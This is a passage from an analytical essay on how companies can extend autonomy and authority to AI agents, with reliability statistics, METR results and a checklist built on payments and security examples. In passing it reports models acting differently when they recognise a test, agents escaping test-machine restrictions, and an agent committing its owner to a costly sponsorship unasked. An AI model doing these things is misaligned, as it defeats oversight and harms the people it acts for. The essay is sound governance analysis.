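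The comparison with a trainee is limited because an agent's model can change overnight, and thousands of copies can share the same weakness. A trainee who was careful in June is still the same person in July, with a career to protect.

### Commercial pressure, changed models and late demotion

Extending trust in stages may turn into steadily removing controls, because each promotion visibly saves money every month, while the loss it makes possible may not occur for years. People also loosen controls without any formal decision. Claude Code users, for example, used full automatic approval more often as they gained experience.

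*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) argues that in healthcare it is dangerous to treat more autonomy as the natural next step once a model performs well. Even at the highest of the paper's three levels, the system acts only in narrow, clearly defined cases under continued supervision. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) similarly keeps records, traceable decisions and human oversight in place at all four of its stages. Both papers propose frameworks, and neither reports a trial of its stages.

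Some rules make drift harder. The person who authorises promotions shouldn't have a target for cutting the clerk's hours. Every promotion can expire after six months unless somebody renews it based on new evidence, so that inaction narrows the agent's permissions. Loosening a demotion limit should need the same authorisation as a promotion, because it has much the same effect. Determined managers can still rewrite all of these rules, which is the best argument for certificates or some other outside check.

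A new model can also inherit the reputation of the one it replaces. The company still calls it "the payments agent", and the permissions belong to the account, so they carry over automatically. After an upgrade, *Soei* replays a fixed set of tests and demotes the agent if one of its measures has worsened. Shajari's system would recognize that evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one, but would keep evidence that didn't depend on the model, such as the bank's record of recovering mistaken payments.

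Sending the agent back to step 1 after every update would be safe but impractical, and a company might respond by postponing updates that fix security flaws. A reasonable compromise is to test the new model on several months of old invoices, including planted frauds, while the old model keeps working. If the new model does at least as well as the old one, it can start at step 2 with a shorter trial. This requires the company to control when the model changes, so it should avoid services that replace the model without notice.

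The hardest objection is that demotion comes after the damage. If the system demotes an agent for errors in more than 5% of its last 100 payments, the agent keeps the permission until somebody has noticed six errors. Six errors cost $3,000 at $500 each but $1.2 million at $200,000 each, so a rule that works well at the lowest stage can be useless at the highest.

A company can reduce this loss by capping the agent's total payments between checks, holding large payments for a day, and demoting the agent after a single serious fault. It can also narrow the agent's authority when conditions change, before any error occurs. But demoting the agent can't recover a deleted archive or a leaked medical file. For actions like these, a long clean record doesn't make the first failure any less harmful, so the company has to prevent such failures in some other way or exclude these actions from the staged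 extension of trust.

Demotion also requires someone who can take over the agent's work. If the company dismisses the clerk after step 5, nobody can approve payments when the system sends the agent back to step 4, and a manager with unpaid suppliers will be tempted to override the demotion. Having the clerk process a small share of invoices by hand every month keeps the lower steps available.

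## How much observed reliability is enough to give an agent more freedom?

The evidence a company needs before it lets an agent act alone depends mainly on how much a single failure could cost. If the company can tolerate an expected loss of $1,000 a month, about six weeks of faultless work is enough to let the payments agent pay up to $500 without approval. With the same tolerance, the agent would need 50 years of faultless work before it could make payments of up to $200,000 without approval.

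### The rule of three

An agent with a clean record may still have a fault rate above zero. An agent that gets one payment in 10,000 wrong has about a 90% chance of making 1,000 payments without a fault. But a clean record makes high fault rates unlikely, because an agent with a high rate would probably have made a fault by now.

Suppose every payment has the same chance p of being faulty, and the payments are independent of one another. The chance of n payments without a fault is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the fault rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

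**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

By the statistical rule of three, a company whose agent has made 300 payments without a fault can be 95% confident that the agent's fault rate is below 1%. After 3,000 such payments, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

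The rule assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only a share d, the bound rises to 3/(dn). If a clerk catches one fault in five, the company needs five times as many clean payments for the same assurance.

It also assumes that the payments are independent and equally risky. A hundred invoices in the same format from one supplier are closer to one trial than to a hundred, because an agent that can read one of them can probably read them all.

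Finally, the company has to choose the number of payments before the test starts. An agent with a 1% fault rate has only a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 clean payments. But if the company restarts the count after every fault, the same agent will eventually pass, on average after about 1,900 payments, or two months.

### Evidence needed at each payment limit

Let N be the number of payments a month, S the loss from a faulty one, and B the expected monthly loss the company will tolerate. Without approval or recovery, the expected loss is NpS. Replacing p with its upper bound, 3/n, and setting the loss equal to B gives the number of clean payments needed:

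**n = 3NS/B**

The table applies this to the payments agent, with N = 1,000 and B = $1,000.

| Payment limit | Highest tolerable fault rate | Clean payments needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 6 weeks |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| $200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 50 years |

A busier agent needs just as long to justify a higher limit, because it collects evidence faster but also has more chances to fail. N cancels out, and the time needed is 3S/B months. Each clean month therefore justifies raising the limit by about $333. A manager can raise the limit from $500 to $200,000 in a minute, but collecting the evidence for that increase through ordinary operation would take about 50 years without a failure.

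The same arithmetic applies to the five-step ladder for extending trust in the agent. To make small payments alone, the agent needed a fault rate below 1%, which can be shown with 300 drafts without a fault, or about two weeks of work. For medium payments, the rate had to be below one in 5,750, which takes 17,250 payments without a fault to show. At 380 medium invoices a month, that would take almost four years.

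A clean-record test can also reject good agents. An agent with a fault rate of one in 500 is just tolerable at the $500 limit, but has only a 5% chance of making 1,500 payments without a fault. It would need a fault rate of about one in 14,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. The company can make the test fairer by running it longer and allowing a fault or two. About 2,400 payments with one fault give the same assurance as 1,500 with none.

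The result depends on B, which is a business decision. A company that can tolerate $10,000 a month needs five years of evidence instead of 50 for the $200,000 limit. Like the earlier loss figures, the formula assumes that every fault costs the full limit, so it works best when applied separately to mistakes and to fraud.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that no available method could show that complex software was this reliable before it had been used extensively.

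Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

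Finding and fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much running time improved a program's reliability less than fourfold. Early testing removes the faults that show up frequently, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

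A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that only another long run without failures can establish confidence in the fixed system. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions after every error should therefore be cautious about counting payments made before the latest rewrite as evidence of the agent's reliability.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. A system that receives one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. The payments agent is such a system. If each test payment takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent could process 600,000 in about four days.

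The difficulty is finding 600,000 different invoices for which somebody knows the right answer. The company receives only 12,000 a year. It could have a program invent the rest, but those would contain only the problems its developers had thought of. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make this point about simulation in general. Faster computers have made very long tests practical, so the doubt is now whether the test environment and the marking method can be trusted.

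### What prior evidence can add

A company usually knows something about an agent before observing it, such as how the developer tests its models or how an earlier version performed. Bayesian statistics lets the company use this knowledge to form an initial belief about how likely each fault rate is, then revise that belief as payments go well or badly.

A Bayesian estimate that starts with almost no prior knowledge is as discouraging as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini show that a system that has run for some period without failure then has only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. An agent that has made 1,500 clean payments therefore has about a 50% chance of making the next 1,500 without an error.

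A company might care about the expected loss rather than a cautious upper bound. If it starts by treating all fault rates as equally likely, its best estimate of the rate after n clean payments is about 1/n, compared with the upper bound of 3/n. That reduces the evidence needed for the $200,000 limit to 200,000 clean payments, which still takes 17 years to collect.

Only a strong prior belief makes a large difference. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Its owner can conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours only if they put that chance at about 46% or more before the test. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief, so the owner needs good grounds for it.

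A developer's past success is weaker evidence of future success than one might expect. If a method has worked in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful model upgrades, the next one therefore has a one in seven chance of falling short.

Pooled records are more promising. If 600 companies each make 1,000 payments a month with the same agent, together they generate 600,000 payments in a month. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, at least if the companies have similar invoices, but poor evidence about faults that would strike every copy at once. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

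The limit on how much reliability evidence can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when they complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. An agent that only sorts invoices into folders by supplier number may well be simple enough to support a stronger claim than one that negotiates with suppliers.

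### Why a clean record may not carry over

These calculations describe the agent under the conditions in which it built its record. A new model or a rewritten prompt changes those conditions, even if the new wording means the same thing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave agents reworded versions of the same instructions and found that many models remained sensitive to the wording. The models handled technical failures, such as a tool timing out, better than they handled rewording.

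An agent that is reliable at one kind of task may also be unreliable at a new kind, even when both are technical work in the same company. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models. Someone who had seen only the monitoring jobs would have badly overestimated how well the agents would do at the coding jobs. OpenAI cautions that its staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures reflect those choices as well as the models' ability.

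Fraudsters can choose when to strike, so it's wrong to assume that every payment carries the same risk. A dishonest supplier who expects the agent's limit to rise can send honest $400 invoices for a year. Each payment adds to the agent's clean record and makes the supplier look more trustworthy. The company then raises the limit, partly because of payments the fraudster arranged.

Many copies of an agent don't give independent evidence about a weakness they share. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies using the same model, every payment went wrong in one month out of 500. To show that such months are no more common than that, observers would need 1,500 months (125 years) without one, however many companies took part.

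Greater authority also makes new harms possible. If an agent has never had permission to delete records, there are no observations of how reliably it deletes them, even if it has read and drafted carefully for years.

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and that some behave differently when they do. It is uncertain how much this distorts results, since a model may also react to a test without mentioning it. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a simulation. Replaying real invoices through the real software makes a test harder to recognise. Checking a random sample of live payments avoids the problem more completely, because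 those payments aren't a test.

### How reliable current agents are

The most detailed recent measurements of reliability come from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks that involved browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. They attempted each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail.

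One study measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share q of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2q − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, high consistency alone is not enough to justify more freedom, but it does let a company learn which tasks to keep away from the agent.

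All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the more open-ended tasks. The models' stated confidence began to match their actual success more closely, which is useful for deciding when to call a clerk. But on the open-ended tasks, the models got no better at distinguishing their correct answers from wrong ones, and some recent models got worse.

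Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for anyone planning to automate payments.

Their safety score is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so a severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A faulty $200,000 payment costs 400 times as much as a faulty $500 one, so a company would need to replace these weights with ones based on its own losses.

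The number of tasks is also small for judging rare harms. Suppose a model completed all 26 customer-service tasks five times without a severe violation. If all 130 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe violations at 2.3%. Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent, and counting each task once raises the bound to about 11%. Another model judged the violations, and the tests left out deliberate attacks. The results are good evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy, but they aren't enough to certify an agent for large payments.

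Consistency can also vary by question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts, and got each of the others wrong at least once.

METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), are the best-known measure of what agents can do, and they include a rough measure of reliability. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve that relates this time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

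*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's task-length horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The horizon at 80% is less than a fifth as long as the one at 50%. Continuing the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute.

That last figure is only an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so an 80% horizon within that range is hard to estimate precisely.

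The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's time horizon measure is running short of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also stresses that these tasks are cleaner than real work, come mostly from software, and have results that a computer can score. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended,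 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Agents do worse on actual work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. That period is short, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved. Still, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met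 the standard the group expects of an employee.

None of these figures measures how often agents cause harm. An agent that fails METR's test by giving up on a task may have done no harm, and it may appear to succeed when it has paid an invoice twice. Even so, an 80% success rate is far from what the $200,000 limit requires, because it means one failure in five and the company needs fewer than one harmful failure in 200,000.

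### What can supplement a track record

Stress tests can quickly produce evidence about events that are rare in ordinary work. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is a forgery. At 1,000 invoices a month, the agent would take more than 800 years to encounter 1,000 forgeries. The company can instead create 1,000 test forgeries in a few weeks. If the agent pays none of them, the rule of three puts its chance of paying a forgery below 0.3%. At the $200,000 limit, the expected loss from forgery would then be at most $60 a month.

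This estimate depends on how closely the test forgeries resemble real ones. A real fraudster will look for a trick that the testers missed, and may send far more than one forgery in 10,000 after finding it. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that software has no steady relation between stress and failure. An engineer who loads a bridge beyond its normal weight can infer that it will bear less, but an agent that handles a very complicated invoice may still fail on a simple one with an unusual date. Stress tests of software are therefore better at finding faults than at proving reliability.

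Near misses are faults that a check stops before they do harm. If a check stops nine faulty payments for each one that gets through, counting the near misses gives the company ten times as many events to learn from, and it usually gets them earlier. OpenAI's alert of June 27, before the Hugging Face attack, was a similar early warning. The ratio of near misses to losses may change, though, especially if someone learns to get past the check. A month without near misses can also mean that the check has stopped working.

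When reviewers find few faults, planting some helps to show whether the agent is reliable or the reviewers are missing its mistakes. If the company plants 50 faulty payments among real ones and its reviewers find 40, they are probably catching about 80% of such faults. If they also find four real faults in the same batch, it probably contains about five. The estimate holds only for the kinds of fault that the company planted.

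Even together, these methods may not show that the agent is reliable enough to justify a $200,000 limit without other safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody has to depend on extreme reliability. British guidelines for nuclear power told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate mechanisms.

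The same approach can work for the payments agent. Showing that its fault rate is at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 payments without a fault, or two and a half years. Suppose a separate check is then tested on 60 planted faults and stops them all, which shows that it misses at most one faulty payment in 20. If the check and the agent fail independently, at most one payment in 200,000 will be faulty and get through, which is the level that the $200,000 limit requires.

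Two checks may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A second language model reading the same forged invoice could easily make the same mistake as the first. A bank that compares the account number with one the supplier has confirmed by phone is much less likely to make that mistake, because the forged invoice doesn't affect the confirmed number.

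The company needs even less evidence about the agent when there is a hard limit on total loss. If the bank refuses to send more than $1,000 a month to accounts that nobody has verified, fraud through new accounts can't cost more than that, whatever the agent's fault rate. The company can rely on this limit from the agent's first day, as long as the agent can't mark an account as verified.

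## When are high autonomy and wide authority together justified?

A company should grant an agent both high autonomy and wide authority only when waiting for a person's approval would destroy most of the benefit, a narrower permission wouldn't be enough, and everyone who might bear the worst loss could survive it. Few deployments meet all these conditions. A security agent that disconnects infected computers can meet them if its owner limits it carefully. A payments agent that sends up to $200,000 without approval can't, mainly because an invoice can wait for a clerk to review it.

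### Arguments against granting both

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face make the broadest objection in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They sort agents into five levels by how much the model controls what the software does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the program's next step. At the fourth, the model chooses which of the available functions to run and when to stop. At the fifth, the only level they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code. After considering how more autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, they conclude that risks to people grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to weigh against those risks.

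The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports keeping humans involved, but those people also needed a second source of information, because an officer with only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it.

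The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. The unattended payments agent with a $200,000 limit isn't fully autonomous in this sense, as long as the bank enforces the limit. Their analysis doesn't separate autonomy from authority. For example, they expect greater autonomy to increase the risk that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it, but that risk depends as much on access to the account as on a lack of supervision.

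*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) partly answers papers that oppose letting AI systems set or change their own objectives. It argues that an agent with conflicting objectives may only need to adjust them within certain boundaries, which requires much less than unlimited autonomy. But the paper concedes that the line between the two may be very fine, and it leaves open whether allowing such adjustments is worth the risk.

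*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the more limited objection that it is too early to deploy fully autonomous agents in complex real settings. That objection could eventually stop applying if agents improve enough. Mitchell and colleagues would still object, because they want people to keep some control even over an AI with general human-level abilities.

Government advice is stricter about ordinary deployments. In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise requiring human approval for high-impact actions and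 having the system's designers or operators decide which actions those are.

The agencies illustrate the danger with an imaginary procurement agent that has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and inherits the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

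The guidance also recommends phased deployment, in which access and autonomy gradually increase. They seem to have little room to increase if agents must stay with low-risk tasks. The agencies probably regard the restriction as temporary, since they advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

### The cost of withholding freedom

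Anthropic makes the best-documented case for giving agents more autonomy. It concludes from its usage data that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It also argues that people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its evidence also comes mostly from programming, which makes the argument weaker for agents with wide authority.

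Withholding autonomy from an agent uses up people's time and attention. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics of software agents, uses the term "under-delegation" for having an expensive engineer do repetitive work that an agent could do safely. It treats human attention as a limited budget, alongside money and risk. A clerk who spends the morning approving $40 invoices has less time to examine one for $200,000.

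*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates how much review is worth paying for. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, k the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action before errors start to spread. β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is:

**T(a) = (1 − a)k + ah(1 + βa)**

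The first part is the cost of review, and the second is the harm from actions nobody reviews. When h is less than k, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is:

**a* = (k − h) / 2βh**

If the result is more than 1, the agent should take every action without review. If h is greater than k, a person should review everything.

In the payments example, reviewing a payment costs about $4, and one payment in 500 is faulty. With a $1,000 limit, h is therefore $2. If β is 1.5, as in the paper's illustration, the agent should make a third of its payments without review. The average cost is then $3.67 a payment, compared with $4 if the clerk reviews all of them and $5 if she reviews none. With a $200,000 limit, h is $400 and the clerk should review every payment.

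The formula assumes that review prevents all the harm, but real reviewers miss many faults. If reviewers are that unreliable and the possible loss is large, the company should narrow the agent's authority.

Singapore's government framework for agentic AI takes a middle position by allowing organisations to deploy agents once they have assessed the risks and set bounds on what the agents can do. This permits useful autonomy, but each organisation must decide which bounds are tight enough.

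### Why the burden of proof falls on granting both

The case for caution is strongest when an agent has both high autonomy and wide authority, because the possible loss is then largest. In the original payments example, removing approval and raising the limit to $200,000 together add $399,800 a month to the expected loss, about five times the sum of what each change would add alone.

The evidence is also weakest for combining high autonomy with wide authority. An agent can build a record of making small payments alone and of making large payments with a clerk's approval. Neither record shows how it would handle large payments alone, when a fraudster has the most to gain and no clerk reviews the payment. At the $200,000 limit, the company would need decades of faultless work to get that evidence from ordinary operation.

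Correction also comes latest when people only review a log. A clerk can refuse a bad payment before it leaves the account, but someone who reads about it in a log can only try to recover the money. People may also become worse at correcting an agent the longer they rely on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practised its operators are when they have to take over. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain. Lack of practice also weakens human approval, because it makes clerks worse at reviewing payments.

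For these reasons, whoever wants to give an agent both high autonomy and wide authority should have to justify it. They should compare the agent with the best realistic alternative, and count that alternative's mistakes too. For example, if overworked clerks lose more to fraud than the agent would, keeping the clerks isn't the cautious choice.

### When waiting does the damage

The presumption against giving an agent both high autonomy and wide authority is weakest when delay causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that having a human in the loop is often impractical, sometimes because decisions happen too quickly. Responding to a cyber attack is one example.

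Suppose malicious software infects one computer in a company, the number of infected computers doubles every three minutes, and restoring each one costs $5,000. An on-call analyst needs 15 minutes to respond, by which time 32 computers are infected and restoring them costs $160,000. An agent that disconnects the first computer within seconds keeps the cost to $5,000, so waiting for the analyst costs an extra $155,000. These figures are invented, but waiting for a person adds to the damage in any attack that spreads much faster than people respond.

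The agent will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the first computer to trigger an alert is the company's sales server, which brings in $60,000 an hour. Disconnecting it until the analyst arrives costs $15,000, whether or not the attack is real. If the attack is real, disconnecting the server prevents a $155,000 loss. The agent should therefore disconnect it if the chance of a real attack is above about 10%, because 10% of $155,000 is roughly $15,000. This means an agent can be justified in acting on alerts even if most of them are false alarms.

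Speed alone doesn't justify using a language model, though. An ordinary program can disconnect any computer that shows a known sign of infection, and an attacker can't use written instructions to make it do anything else. The agent is worth its added risk only if it recognises attacks that fixed rules miss, and the company can test this by running the agent and the program on recordings of past attacks.

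Also, only part of the response is urgent. Disconnecting a computer can't wait, but wiping it or deleting its owner's account can. A security agent that is allowed to do all three without approval has more authority than the emergency requires.

### Seven questions before granting both

A company should give an agent both high autonomy and wide authority only if the agent meets every condition in the table.

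| Question | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Would waiting for approval destroy the benefit? | Delay costs more than the faults a reviewer would prevent |
| Could a smaller grant do the job? | No: the owner has already split, capped and time-limited the authority as far as the task allows |
| How bad is the worst loss? | Controls outside the agent limit it to an amount that everyone affected could survive |
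| Can someone undo the action? | Yes, in tests and without the agent's help, or the loss is only money the owner can spare |
| Does monitoring act fast enough? | Someone can take control before losses exceed the limit |
| Who answers for the outcome? | A named person accepts responsibility, and the organisation can compensate anyone it harms |
| What ends the grant? | It expires unless someone renews it, and a serious fault or changed conditions end it sooner |

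Asking whether a smaller grant of autonomy or authority would be enough will probably rule out the most proposals. A company can often let an agent act alone in routine cases and send the rest to a person. It can also issue a permission only when the agent needs it, so that anyone who steals the agent's password at another time gets much less access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such temporary credentials for high-impact actions.

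The worst loss an agent can cause includes what it can commit its owner to, as well as what it can spend directly. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. A cap on card payments wouldn't have stopped the agent from making that promise. Any agent that can write to strangers in its owner's name can make similar promises, unless a person or a separate check reviews its messages before they are sent.

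Companies can measure whether monitoring is fast enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Suppose an agent makes one $10,000 payment a minute, and a clerk takes 5 minutes to notice an alert and another 25 to understand it. The agent can send $300,000 before she stops it. The company could cap payments at $50,000 an hour or have the system pause the agent as soon as the alert sounds. Helping her notice the alert sooner would do less, because most of the delay comes after she has seen it.

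A company shouldn't be able to avoid the seven questions by having a reviewer who approves everything. The same paper suggests checking whether approval is more than a formality by looking at how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals.

### One deployment that passes and one that fails

Suppose the company with the sales server wants to deploy the security agent, and tests show that the agent catches attacks that fixed rules miss. Without an analyst's approval, the agent may disconnect at most one server and 50 ordinary computers a day, for up to an hour each. The network equipment enforces these limits, and the agent can't change them. Disconnecting an ordinary computer costs $100 an hour. Disconnecting the sales server costs more than the $10,000 cut-off used earlier, so the agent has wide authority as well as high autonomy.

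The other deployment is the unattended payments agent with a $200,000 limit and no daily cap.

| Question | Security agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would waiting for approval destroy the benefit? | Yes: a 15-minute delay costs $155,000 | No: an invoice can wait a day |
| Could a smaller grant do the job? | No: it can only disconnect computers, for an hour, up to a daily cap | Yes: a clerk could approve the 20 largest invoices |
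| How bad is the worst loss? | $65,000 a day | Everything in the bank account |
| Can someone undo the action? | An analyst can reconnect a computer from a separate system | Only if the bank can recall the money |
| Does monitoring act fast enough? | An analyst responds in 15 minutes, and disconnections lapse after an hour | Someone reads the log once a month |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The head of security | Nobody in particular |
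| What ends the grant? | It expires every three months, or after a serious mistake | Nothing |
| **Result** | **Pass** | **Fail** |

The security agent's worst daily loss is $60,000 for the server and $5,000 for the other computers. An attacker might try to cause this loss by faking signs of infection, so that the agent disconnects the company's computers. The daily cap limits the damage this can do. It also means a large, real attack will soon exceed what the agent can handle alone, so the company still needs its analyst.

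The agent's cap is only as reliable as the systems that enforce it. OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions on their test machines before they reached Hugging Face. A security agent runs in a network full of valuable credentials, so the company should have testers try to make it exceed its cap, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

Passing also depends on who uses the computers. In a hospital, the agent could disconnect a machine that nurses rely on to monitor patients. Reconnecting it an hour later wouldn't undo the harm to the patients, who never agreed to the risk. The hospital would have to bar the agent from disconnecting such machines or require approval first, even though an infection could spread in the meantime.

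Even the company's version doesn't fit the agencies' advice, because disconnecting a sales server is not a low-risk task. The company could argue that its managers approved the response in advance, when they decided which computers the agent may disconnect and for how long. This would meet the agencies' request for human approval before high-impact actions if one approval can cover a class of actions. That seems reasonable for a short, reversible disconnection, because the managers can foresee nearly everything the agent might do with the permission.

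A daily cap, a restriction to verified accounts and a clerk's approval for large invoices would fix most of the payments agent's failures. The agent would no longer have both high autonomy and wide authority over the same payments, but it would still do nearly all the work.

### What an insurer would charge

A company that grants both might try to insure against the result. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains. It prices each job using the agent's record of actions, the customer's exposed assets and the terms of the policy. The pricing starts with a weight for how irreversible each action is:

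| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0 |
| Change a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Delete something that has a restore path | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other outside message | 0.80 |
| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Delete something permanently | 1.00 |

The method multiplies this weight by a combined rating of how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the job the action comes, and how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss. A company can change the default weights, for example if its backups make some deletions easier to reverse.

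Giving every read a weight of zero is questionable, because once a stranger has read a medical record, nobody can undo the disclosure. The study's own review of about 10,000 public cyber incidents linked 93% of them to the exposure of private data or secrets.

The scores for single actions feed into an estimate of the loss from the whole job. The premium is then:

**premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases**

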